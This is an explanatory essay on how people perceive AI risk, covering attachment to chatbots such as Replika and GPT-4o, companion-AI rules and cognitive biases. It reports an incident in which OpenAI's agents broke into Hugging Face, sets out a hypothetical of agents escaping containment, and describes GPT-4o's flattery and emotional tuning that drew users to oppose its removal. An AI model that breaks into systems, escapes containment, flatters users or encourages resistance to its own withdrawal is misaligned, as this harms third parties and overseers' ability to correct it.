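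Slovic's research gives each side some support. Lay people who rated nuclear power as riskier than X-rays were largely responding to catastrophe, consent and fairness, which are reasonable concerns. As Slovic and Weber point out, even the choice to count every death equally is a value judgement. But the affect heuristic is harder for Kahan and Roeser to defend, because people who learn that a technology is useful and conclude that it is less likely to hurt them are using a feeling to answer a factual question rather than perceiving a moral truth.

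This suggests using feelings to help judge which risks are acceptable, and evidence to judge how likely they are. Kahan would reply that the two judgments are hard to separate, because people's values also affect which facts they believe. That is a serious practical difficulty, but it applies to experts too. An engineer who loves her work may underestimate its dangers for the same reason that a frightened neighbour overestimates them.

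Advanced AI also weakens Sunstein's case for relying on experts. Toxicologists can compare a chemical's predicted harm with records of people exposed to it. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check Hubinger's 10% estimate against, so it rests on arguments and judgement. It may still be better than a layman's guess, but a government that shielded its decisions from public feeling would rely on the feelings and judgement of a much smaller group, many of whom work for the companies it has to regulate.

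A regulator could learn from public fear and anger without doing everything people demand. Suppose she gets 10,000 angry letters about an AI system that screens applicants for housing. If most of the writers fear that the system will seize control of the electricity grid, she can check whether it has any access to the grid and explain her findings. If they are angry because nobody told them that a machine had rejected them, she has learned of a wrong that an accuracy test would not have revealed and that more accurate software would not fix.

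## Attachment to AI systems and the belief that they have minds

Some people love a particular chatbot, even though most Americans think AI is bad for society. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that users protested when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, and that the company brought it back within 24 hours. Such attachment can make a system hard to withdraw, even if it is unsafe.

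Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings and intentions, to things that are not human. People do this with little prompting. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that mostly turned people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

Modern chatbots offer many more cues. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reviews research in which human-like names, voices, small talk and a stable personality all encouraged people to treat a system as a social partner. Fluent language is probably a powerful cue, because until recently only people could hold a conversation. Memory adds to the effect, because a chatbot that asks how someone is coping without the dog that died last spring seems to have cared enough to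 remember. Chatbots also express feelings, since a model trained on human writing will produce "I'm so sorry" where a person would.

A developer can add or remove these cues by changing a model's instructions, so the same model can sound affectionate or impersonal.

### Liking, depending and believing

Suppose a company plans to withdraw a chatbot that has three regular users. A retired teacher enjoys joking with it and would be just as happy with another equally funny one. A translator finds it irritating, but she has spent a year fitting it into her work and will lose income if it disappears. A widower believes that it has feelings and that deleting it would be a kind of killing. A good replacement would satisfy the teacher and six months' notice would help the translator, but neither would satisfy the widower.

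A person can also become more dependent on a chatbot while liking it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran trials with 3,532 people and varied how strongly a chatbot's replies invited a personal relationship. Over four weeks, users found the more inviting versions less and less enjoyable, but showed growing signs of attachment and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. A month of extensive use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health. A company that only asked customers how much they enjoyed the product would miss their growing attachment.

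### How many people think chatbots have experiences

In a 2023 survey of 300 Americans, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that about two-thirds saw some possibility that ChatGPT has conscious experience. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites this among several signs that the public is increasingly ready to see current AI as conscious. But the two-thirds includes people who thought it very unlikely.

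Surveys with stricter questions find less belief in AI minds. In the 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, one in five American adults said that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 838 Americans and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. For 2024, the median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among researchers, so the typical member of the public doubted that such systems existed yet. For 2034, the medians were fairly close, at 30% for the public and 25% for researchers.

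Researchers may also misinterpret survey answers. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that people can say things they don't believe. A user who says her chatbot "cares" implies that it is conscious, but she may mean it as loosely as a driver who says his car hates the cold. One way to find out is to ask her whether she would pay to keep the chatbot running if she could never talk to it again. The teacher and the translator would have no reason to pay, but the widower might.

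### Chatbot use and loneliness

Companion chatbots, designed for friendship or romance, appeal partly to lonely people. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 participants. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

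At first, voice seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The trial can't show that heavy use caused these differences, because participants chose how long to spend with the chatbot, and lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

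*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than watching videos. This is compatible with the OpenAI and MIT results, because a conversation may make someone feel better that evening without giving them more human company over the following month.

### Replika in 2023

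Replika is a companion app made by the American company Luka, and many of its paying users had romantic and erotic conversations with their chatbots. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Within days, users around the world found that their companions refused erotic conversation. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the order contributed to this change.

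Many Replika users reacted to the change as though someone had died. Lai describes a case study in which users expressed grief and betrayal, and treated the change as a moral wrong rather than a product update. Moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka restored the old version only for users who had joined before 1 February. In 2025 the Italian authority fined the company €5 million for breaking data protection rules.

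Luka's compromise spared existing users and prevented new attachments of the same kind. But it would be a poor response to a serious danger, because it gave the old version back to the people who had been most exposed to it.

### GPT-4o, from default to retirement

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from May 2024, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI did not sell it as a companion. In April 2025, the company reversed an update that had made the model too flattering, and traced the flattery partly to training on users' thumbs-up ratings.

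On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most users without warning. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying users and, as VentureBeat reports, promised substantial notice before any future removal.

In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. In November, an OpenAI employee wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned", meaning that it did not reliably behave as it should, and that he hoped it would die soon. By then, several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to their relatives' suicides.

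On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not give safety as a reason. Wu found that protest posts peaked around the retirement, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

Some people were still campaigning to save GPT-4o in October. QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI announced on 14 October that it would shut down the last general versions there on 14 January 2027.

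### Who protested, and why

Lai studied 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described practical dependence on it, and 6% did both, so most of the posts that described practical dependence did not express attachment.

Wu's collection covers eight months and contains 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the one in dispute, sorted them by theme and reason. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal alternative. Each post could count towards up to two reasons. Because people gave these reasons in public, some who missed GPT-4o as a companion may have cited users' rights instead.

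Lai concludes that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a protest about rights, because posts that described a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because both measures came from the wording of the same posts, and people who complain that a company took away their choice are already close to talking about rights.

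The people who posted were probably a small minority of those who used the model. OpenAI had reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If its 0.1% figure refers to a group of that size, GPT-4o had about 800,000 daily users, more than 100 times the number of accounts in Wu's collection. Critics quoted in ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It* objected that use had fallen because OpenAI had made another model the default and put GPT-4o behind a paywall. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o, which is still a small share.

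### Withdrawing a system that people love

Luka and OpenAI both removed something without warning and then partly restored it. OpenAI's second attempt at removal succeeded, after it adjusted the replacement and gave 15 days' notice. The notice may not explain the success, because OpenAI also had fewer users to lose by then. The second protest was larger than the one that had made OpenAI back down, which suggests that the size of a protest is a poor guide to whether a company will yield.

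A regulator that found a chatbot too dangerous to run would face a harder decision than either company, since neither was acting on such a finding. Suppose the chatbot has 800,000 users and each month causes serious harm to one in 100,000 of them. Six months' notice would allow 48 more cases of serious harm, and two weeks' notice about 4. Suppose also that removing the chatbot overnight would seriously harm one user in 50,000, or 16 people. Two weeks' notice would be worthwhile if it prevented more than 4 of those 16 cases. Six months' notice could not be worthwhile, because it would allow 48 cases and prevent at most 16.

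These numbers are invented, and a regulator would struggle to estimate the real ones. The example still shows that attachment can justify a short delay in shutting down even a harmful system, and that the case for delay weakens quickly as the danger grows. If the system might help someone build a weapon, the regulator should switch it off the same day and spend money on helping its users.

She can also reduce the loss by letting people take their conversation history to another service. Lai describes how some users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, tried to recreate their companion's personality elsewhere, and having the history would make this easier. It would also help the translator, but it might carry an unhealthy dependence over to a system the regulator has never examined.

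### China's rules on human-like services

China has tried to prevent unhealthy attachment to AI. Five government agencies published rules on human-like AI services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

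Providers must not flatter users excessively, induce emotional dependence or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind them how long they have been using the service. When a user asks to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly. Providers must not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. Providers must assess a service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

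The rules also require a provider that discovers a major safety risk to act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service. A provider can therefore suspend a service for safety reasons even if users are attached to it. A provider that closes a service must tell users in advance or, if it can't, publish a notice promptly. The rules set no minimum notice period and do not require a replacement.

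These rules might not have helped in either of the cases above, because the duty to give notice applies to closing a service, and Replika and ChatGPT both stayed open while the personality that users cared about disappeared. Work assistants and question-answering services are exempt if they do not involve continuing emotional interaction. That exemption is hard to apply to a model like GPT-4o, because some people used it to write business plans and others fell in love with it.

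The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation damages someone's health. The authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which would deter a large company much more.

### What attachment is evidence of

Users who are attached to an AI system may defend it for reasons unrelated to its safety. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considered users' attachment to GPT-4o a safety concern in itself, because a model tuned to their emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. This can happen without the model planning it, since training on users' approval tends to produce models that users want to keep. A person who loves a chatbot may also judge it safer, through the affect heuristic, and defer to it more readily. A capable system with a hidden flaw could then have many sincere supporters who knew nothing about the flaw.

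On the opposite reading, attachment is evidence of a moral claim that a detached calculation would miss. When a government floods a valley for a reservoir, an engineer who counts only the market value of the houses misses part of what the villagers lose, and she learns of it from their grief. Similarly, OpenAI's 0.1% figure measures how many people would lose GPT-4o, but not how much each would lose. The users have this claim even if the model feels nothing.

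Some users also claim that the model itself has feelings that deserve consideration. No agreed test for consciousness exists, and a model that learned from human accounts of feelings can describe feelings whether or not it has any. Experts have dismissed real suffering before. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia. Some parents objected to this practice, which was partly due to many doctors' mistaken belief that newborns barely felt pain.

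I think attachment to an AI system is good evidence of what users stand to lose but poor evidence that the system has a mind. People grieved for GPT-4o and called its successor cold, but GPT-4o's warmer tone is no reason to think it was more likely to feel anything. A developer can quickly change a model's tone and may do so to sell subscriptions, whereas a baby's cry was not designed for a commercial purpose.

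A company unsure whether its models matter morally can keep their weights after retiring them. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to do this for every model it had publicly released. Storage is cheap, and it lets the company run a model again if retiring it turns out to have been a mistake. Publishing the weights, as the GPT-4o campaigners want, would also let users run the model themselves. But once thousands of people had copies, no company or regulator could withdraw the model, however dangerous it turned out to be.

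## Errors in judging fast, rare and unprecedented risks

A regulator who may have to withdraw an AI system needs to estimate how dangerous it is. This is difficult because AI improves quickly, serious accidents have been rare, and the worst outcomes people warn about have never happened. Psychologists and economists have found that people make consistent mistakes about fast growth, large numbers, lucky escapes, detailed stories and sacrifices they must make today.

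### Underestimating exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor each period, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked what it would read five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 each year, so it would reach about 22,000. Nine in ten people answered less than half that.

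Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, modeled such answers as if people applied less than a fifth of the true growth exponent. Someone who applied exactly a fifth would expect the index to grow 20% a year and would predict about 400.

Later studies have also found that people underestimate exponential growth. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended straight-line trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans in March 2020 how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days. People guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, because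 they imagined something close to a straight line. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In later experiments, people who got help with the arithmetic supported social distancing more, so the mistake can affect which policies people want.

People's estimates of growth also depend on how officials describe it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, people estimated how many cases an outbreak of 974 would reach in 30 days. Those told that cases grew by 26% a day gave a median answer of 15,000, when the correct answer was about a million. Those told that cases doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate, gave a median answer of 256,000. Logarithmic charts, which show steady exponential growth as a straight line, are a less reliable remedy. *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that they led people to overestimate future growth and misread the current figures.

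A legislator could make the same mistake about AI. METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a system succeeds at in half of its attempts. If that time is one hour today and doubles every four months, it will reach 64 hours in two years, after six doublings. If it instead grows by one hour every four months, it will reach only 7 hours. A legislator who expects 7 hours may think that a law passed in two years will come soon enough.

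The four-month doubling is an assumption, and the forecast is very sensitive to it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but about 196 days since 2019. A one-hour time horizon would grow to about 290 hours in two years at the faster rate and about 13 hours at the slower one. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the length of task that systems complete 80% of the time was doubling about every four months. That month METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which makes it hard to tell whether the best systems are still following the trend.

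Expecting growth to slow is often reasonable, because most exponential growth in ordinary life does slow down. Epidemics, for example, slow as they run out of people to infect. A legislator who expects AI progress to level off may well be right, but she should be able to say what will slow it, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, and roughly when.

People also underestimate how much slowing exponential growth achieves. When *Intuition and exponential growth* asked how many cases would be prevented by cutting daily growth from 26% to 9%, the median answer was 8,600, while the correct answer was about 986,000. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* found that most people's answers were too low even by their own estimates of the two growth paths. In the AI example, lengthening the doubling time from four months to eight would reduce the two-year figure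 from 64 hours to 8. Someone who assumes linear growth will expect a much smaller difference and may think a slowdown is not worth negotiating.

### Scope neglect

Scope neglect means responding about as strongly to a small harm as to a much larger one. The best-known experiment on it came out of the legal dispute over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to set the damages it owed partly by asking the public what the lost wildlife was worth, so it paid researchers to test whether such surveys were accurate.

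Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers in two malls in the state of Georgia how much their households would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. About 400 people read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 400 read 20,000, and a third group read 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group.

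Exxon had an obvious interest in this result, and the researchers excluded 29% of the answers as unusable. The economist Michael Hanemann also pointed out that the questionnaire described the three losses as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, so some shoppers may have thought that all three were small. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson counted more than 30 other tests that asked separate groups about different amounts of a good, and argued that people in well-designed surveys are usually willing to pay more for more of it. Defenders of these surveys accept that scope neglect sometimes happens, but recent work has not settled how common it is. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked Norwegians about oil spills of four sizes and got an ambiguous result in their main analysis.

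A flat response to larger numbers may also be reasonable. One reader objects in a discussion of *Scope insensitivity* that a person who would give $100 to save 10 swans cannot give $1,000,000 to save 100,000, whatever she thinks the swans are worth. Limited budgets explain why offers don't rise a hundredfold, but not why a $25 offer doesn't rise at all.

Governments have to divide their budgets among dangers of very different sizes. If voters are equally alarmed by an AI failure that could disrupt one hospital and by one that could disrupt every hospital in the country, an agency that follows their alarm will spend the same on both. It may be spending too much on the first or too little on the second, and scope neglect alone does not show which.

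Each shopper in the Exxon study saw only one number and had nothing to compare it with. An agency can correct for this by showing decision-makers several risks side by side. Scaling down large figures also helps. Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022), in *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, found that people had trouble telling government programmes costing millions from those costing billions, and did better when the researchers scaled the figures down to thousands or less.

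### Near-misses that feel like successes

A near-miss is an event that could have ended in harm but by luck did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. Each participant read a version in which the manager's decisions ended in success, failure or a near-miss. Participants rated the manager who had a near-miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and both much more highly than the one who failed.

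In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near-misses chose riskier options than people who were unaware of them. Those who knew felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure.

The same near-miss can worry an inspector or slightly reassure her, depending on what she counts as the result. Suppose she thinks a company's containment of its AI agents is equally likely to be sound or weak. Agents escape from sound containment in 1% of tests and from weak containment in 20%, and one escape in ten does serious damage. An agent then escapes in a test but does no damage. If she records the escape, the probability that the containment is weak rises from 50% to 95%, because escapes are 20 times as common when it is weak. If she records only that the test did no damage, the probability falls to 49.5%.

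Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that Dillon, Tinsley and their colleague Matthew Cronin found similar complacency about floods and hurricanes among both risk professionals and the public. But near-misses do not always reassure people. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* explains the researchers' distinction between a "resilient" near-miss, in which good precautions seem to have prevented the accident, and a "vulnerable" one, in which only luck seems to have prevented it. People can often see the same event either way. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* found, among 298 respondents, that some people tend towards one reading more than others do.

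Much of this evidence comes from a single team and from imagined decisions, and real behaviour can differ. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of South Carolina, which Hurricane Bertha threatened but missed in 1996. The researchers found no sign that this false alarm made residents less willing to evacuate when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, but for anyone worried about an attack on a power grid, it was also a near-miss. An official may feel reassured if she thinks about how OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, but probably not if she thinks about the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and that discovery.

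Agencies can make near-misses harder to overlook by collecting reports of them separately from accidents. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots report dangerous incidents, including those that harmed nobody. A similar system for AI would require companies to report every escape, whatever the agent did afterwards.

### Detailed stories and the conjunction fallacy

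In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. In one version, 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

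Professional forecasters have also judged a detailed scenario more likely than one of its parts. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although its scenario required an additional event. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

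Other researchers have repeated the Linda result many times but disagree about what it means. Some participants may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Far fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. In 2001 Kahneman and a critic, Ralph Hertwig, ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The effect persisted under some wordings of this kind and disappeared under others, and the two men still disagreed about how to interpret it.

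The fallacy matters for AI because much of the public debate consists of stories about the future. If a scenario has five steps and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario is only 33% likely (0.8⁵), but a well-written account of it may feel much more probable. This applies equally to reassuring stories, such as one in which a company finds a flaw, tells the regulator, and persuades its rivals to stop selling similar systems until somebody fixes it.

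A regulator can also make the opposite mistake, by rejecting each disaster scenario as far-fetched and concluding that the overall risk is small. If ten independent routes to a disaster each have a 2% chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 18%. She should therefore ask for an estimate of the total risk before she reads the scenarios, and then check whether they reveal routes that the estimate left out.

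### Why governments keep postponing safeguards

People who judge a danger correctly may still put off dealing with it. Present bias means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that arrive immediately. Economists often describe it with the quasi-hyperbolic model, which David Laibson made popular in the 1990s. It gives a plan this value today:

V = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is this year's benefit or cost, u₁ is next year's, and so on. The factor δ reduces the value of each result a little more for every year of delay. The factor β reduces the value of all future results by the same proportion. A person with a β of 1 has no present bias.

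A hypothetical government with a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.98 can pay 10 now for a safeguard, such as a laboratory to test AI models, that will prevent 15 in damage five years from now.

| Start date | Cost, as valued today | Benefit, as valued today | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 10 | 0.6 × 0.98⁵ × 15 = 8.1 | Refuse |
| Next year | 0.6 × 0.98 × 10 = 5.9 | 0.6 × 0.98⁶ × 15 = 8.0 | Approve |

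The government refuses to start now but approves a start next year, since β then reduces the cost as well as the benefit. A year later the cost is immediate again, so the government compares a cost of 10 with a discounted benefit of 8.1, refuses, and approves a start in the following year. If nothing else changes, it can endorse the laboratory every year and never build it. The minister can be sincere each time she approves the plan, because at that moment she does prefer it to doing nothing.

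Without present bias, the benefit would be worth 13.6 today and the government would build the laboratory at once.

In an early experiment on such preferences, published in 1981, Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, so people demanded far more for waiting the first month than for each later month. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen later found the reversal that the model predicts. In their study, most office workers chose fruit when they ordered a snack for the following week, but most chose something less healthy when the snack arrived and they could change their minds.

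The bias is often weaker than in the example. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) pooled 220 estimates of β and found that people were present-biased on average, but that the typical β was much closer to 1 than to 0.6. The government in the example would build the laboratory if its β were above about 0.74. But elections could have the same effect as a low β. A minister who pays for the laboratory this year may lose votes for it next year, and somebody else will be in office when it prevents the damage.

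Waiting is sensible if the safeguard will soon be cheaper or if a study due next year will show whether it works. A minister with such a reason can say what would make her begin. If she can't, it is better to pass a law a year before the money is needed, so that the work starts automatically. Her successors could still stop the work, but they would have to repeal the law publicly instead of doing nothing.

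### Whether bias makes people underrate AI risk

Several writers have argued that human psychology leads people to take the risk of catastrophe too lightly. In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety research, argued that the availability heuristic leads people to underrate the risk of extinction because nobody remembers one. He also argued that people neglect scope, and observed that those who would be horrified by the death of one child can discuss the end of humanity with detachment, as if it belonged to a separate kind of thinking.

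The AI researcher Andrew Critch drew up a similar list in 2018 for people who build AI. Many findings in psychology had recently failed to replicate, so he chose biases that had been studied extensively. One is the illusion of control, an unrealistic confidence in one's own chance of success, which a review of 53 experiments had examined. Another is the tendency to like things more after repeated exposure, which a review of 208 experiments had found to be robust. A developer who has worked with a system for a year may therefore come to trust it only because it is familiar. Critch also listed scope neglect, optimism about one's own prospects, and persisting with failing projects. He did not include motivated reasoning, which may matter more for people whose income depends on AI.

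These biases are well documented, but the experiments mostly concerned games of chance, unfamiliar pictures, illness and similar subjects. They did not test whether AI developers misjudge their own systems. Critch acknowledged that scope neglect could make people overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it. He concentrated on underestimation because he thought that AI researchers at the time were well funded and generally optimistic. A list of biases cannot establish that claim about the researchers' circumstances.

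Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested how people think about extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 participants from Britain and the United States. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than the difference between the first and second, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

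Most participants disagreed. They thought that people should prevent extinction, but in the basic version only 23% of those who ranked the outcomes as expected judged the difference between losing 80% and losing everyone to be the greater one. The share rose to about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they told people that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future. People seem to focus on the deaths and suffering of those alive at the time unless prompted to think about what would follow.

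Participants were judging how bad extinction would be, not how likely it is, so this does not show that they underestimate the risk. Their answer is not clearly a mistake either, since many philosophers doubt that it wrongs anyone to prevent future people from existing. But participants answered differently after thinking about the future, so a government that asks the public about extinction should at least raise the long-term consequences before recording their opinions.

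People who think the public exaggerates the danger can also cite psychology. Films and novels have depicted AI disasters in detail for decades, and the conjunction fallacy can make a detailed story seem more likely than it is. Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning, and each group then thought its imagined winner had a better chance. Researchers who spend their careers imagining how AI could kill everyone may be prone to the same effect, and availability cascades can spread their fears.

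The same biases can therefore support either side:

| Bias | How it could make people too relaxed about AI | How it could make people too cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth bias | They expect slow progress | After learning of the bias, they extend a curve that is about to flatten |
| Scope neglect | They treat a global disaster like a local one | They treat a local failure like a global disaster |
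| Near-miss bias | They take a lucky escape as proof of safety | They take a well-contained fault as proof of danger |
| Conjunction fallacy | They believe a detailed story of rescue | They believe a detailed story of catastrophe |
| Present bias | They postpone a safeguard | They give up large future benefits to avoid disruption now |

Yudkowsky warned against using accusations of bias to dismiss arguments. Any unwelcome idea, true or false, will resemble at least one known error, so he advised critics to find the factual mistakes in an argument before they explain the psychology of the person making it. If a company dismisses a warning as the product of too much science fiction, a regulator should ask which step of the warning is wrong. If a campaigner dismisses the company's view as optimism bias, she should ask which step of the company's reasoning is wrong.

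### What experts predicted and what happened

Past forecasts are better evidence of which way people err, because anyone can compare them with the outcome.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, after 40 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, 2016: AI will be better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists |
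| Paid forecasters, 2021: the best AI will score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022 | It scored 50.3% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022: an AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (2.3% chance according to skilled forecasters, 8.6% according to experts) | Two companies' systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 |

Early AI pioneers expected progress much too soon, while more recent forecasters have often expected it too late, at least on tests with definite answers. But predictions that AI would replace people in particular jobs have remained premature, partly because a radiologist, for example, does much more than read scans, and partly because hospitals, insurers and courts change slowly.

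Individual examples can mislead, because people remember forecasts that failed badly. An event with a 2.3% chance should also happen about one time in 43, so one such surprise does not prove that the forecasters were careless. Systematic exercises are more informative. In the 2022 tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, both groups also underestimated progress on several other AI tests, and the experts did somewhat better than the skilled generalists. The 2021 forecasters underestimated how capable AI would become but overestimated how robust it would be. Jacob Steinhardt, the AI researcher who commissioned their forecasts, found that image recognition became resistant to deliberate tampering more slowly than they had expected. The two errors together should worry a regulator more than either one alone.

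Expert forecasts have also changed sharply. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In a larger survey a year later, the forecast for the same question was 2047, 13 years sooner. A shift that large in one year suggests that the 2060 date was not a firm basis for policy, and the 2047 date may not be either.

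These results don't directly test forecasts of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the skilled forecasters' was 0.38%. The experts were better at predicting AI test results, which is a modest reason to take their higher figure seriously, because more capable systems could do more damage. But people who predict mathematics scores well could still be wrong about whether humans will keep control of the systems that achieve them.

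Regulators can rely less on such forecasts by tying rules to measured abilities instead of dates. A law could require independent testing once a system completes a certain share of week-long tasks, whether that happens next year or in 2040. The rule would cost companies little until it applied to them. If progress were fast, it would take effect without legislators having to notice in time and pass a new law. Somebody has to build tests for such long tasks before systems can do them, and pay for that work now even though the benefit may arrive years later.

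## Motivated reasoning, party loyalty and political money

Scope neglect and exponential growth bias can mislead people who have no stake in the answer, but many people who judge AI do have one. A tester may own shares in the company whose model she tests, and a voter may belong to a party whose leader has called warnings about AI a hoax.

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants. Suppose three legislators vote against compulsory safety tests for AI models. Allen misread a table and thinks models fail one time in 1,000, when they fail one time in 100. Baker read the table correctly but thinks faster medical research is worth the risk. Clark's party wanted the tests defeated, so she spent a day hunting for mistakes in the report that favoured them, then accepted the report against them after reading its summary. The correct figure should change Allen's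 vote but won't change Baker's, because he disagrees about what is worth risking. Clark will probably find a reason to doubt the figure.

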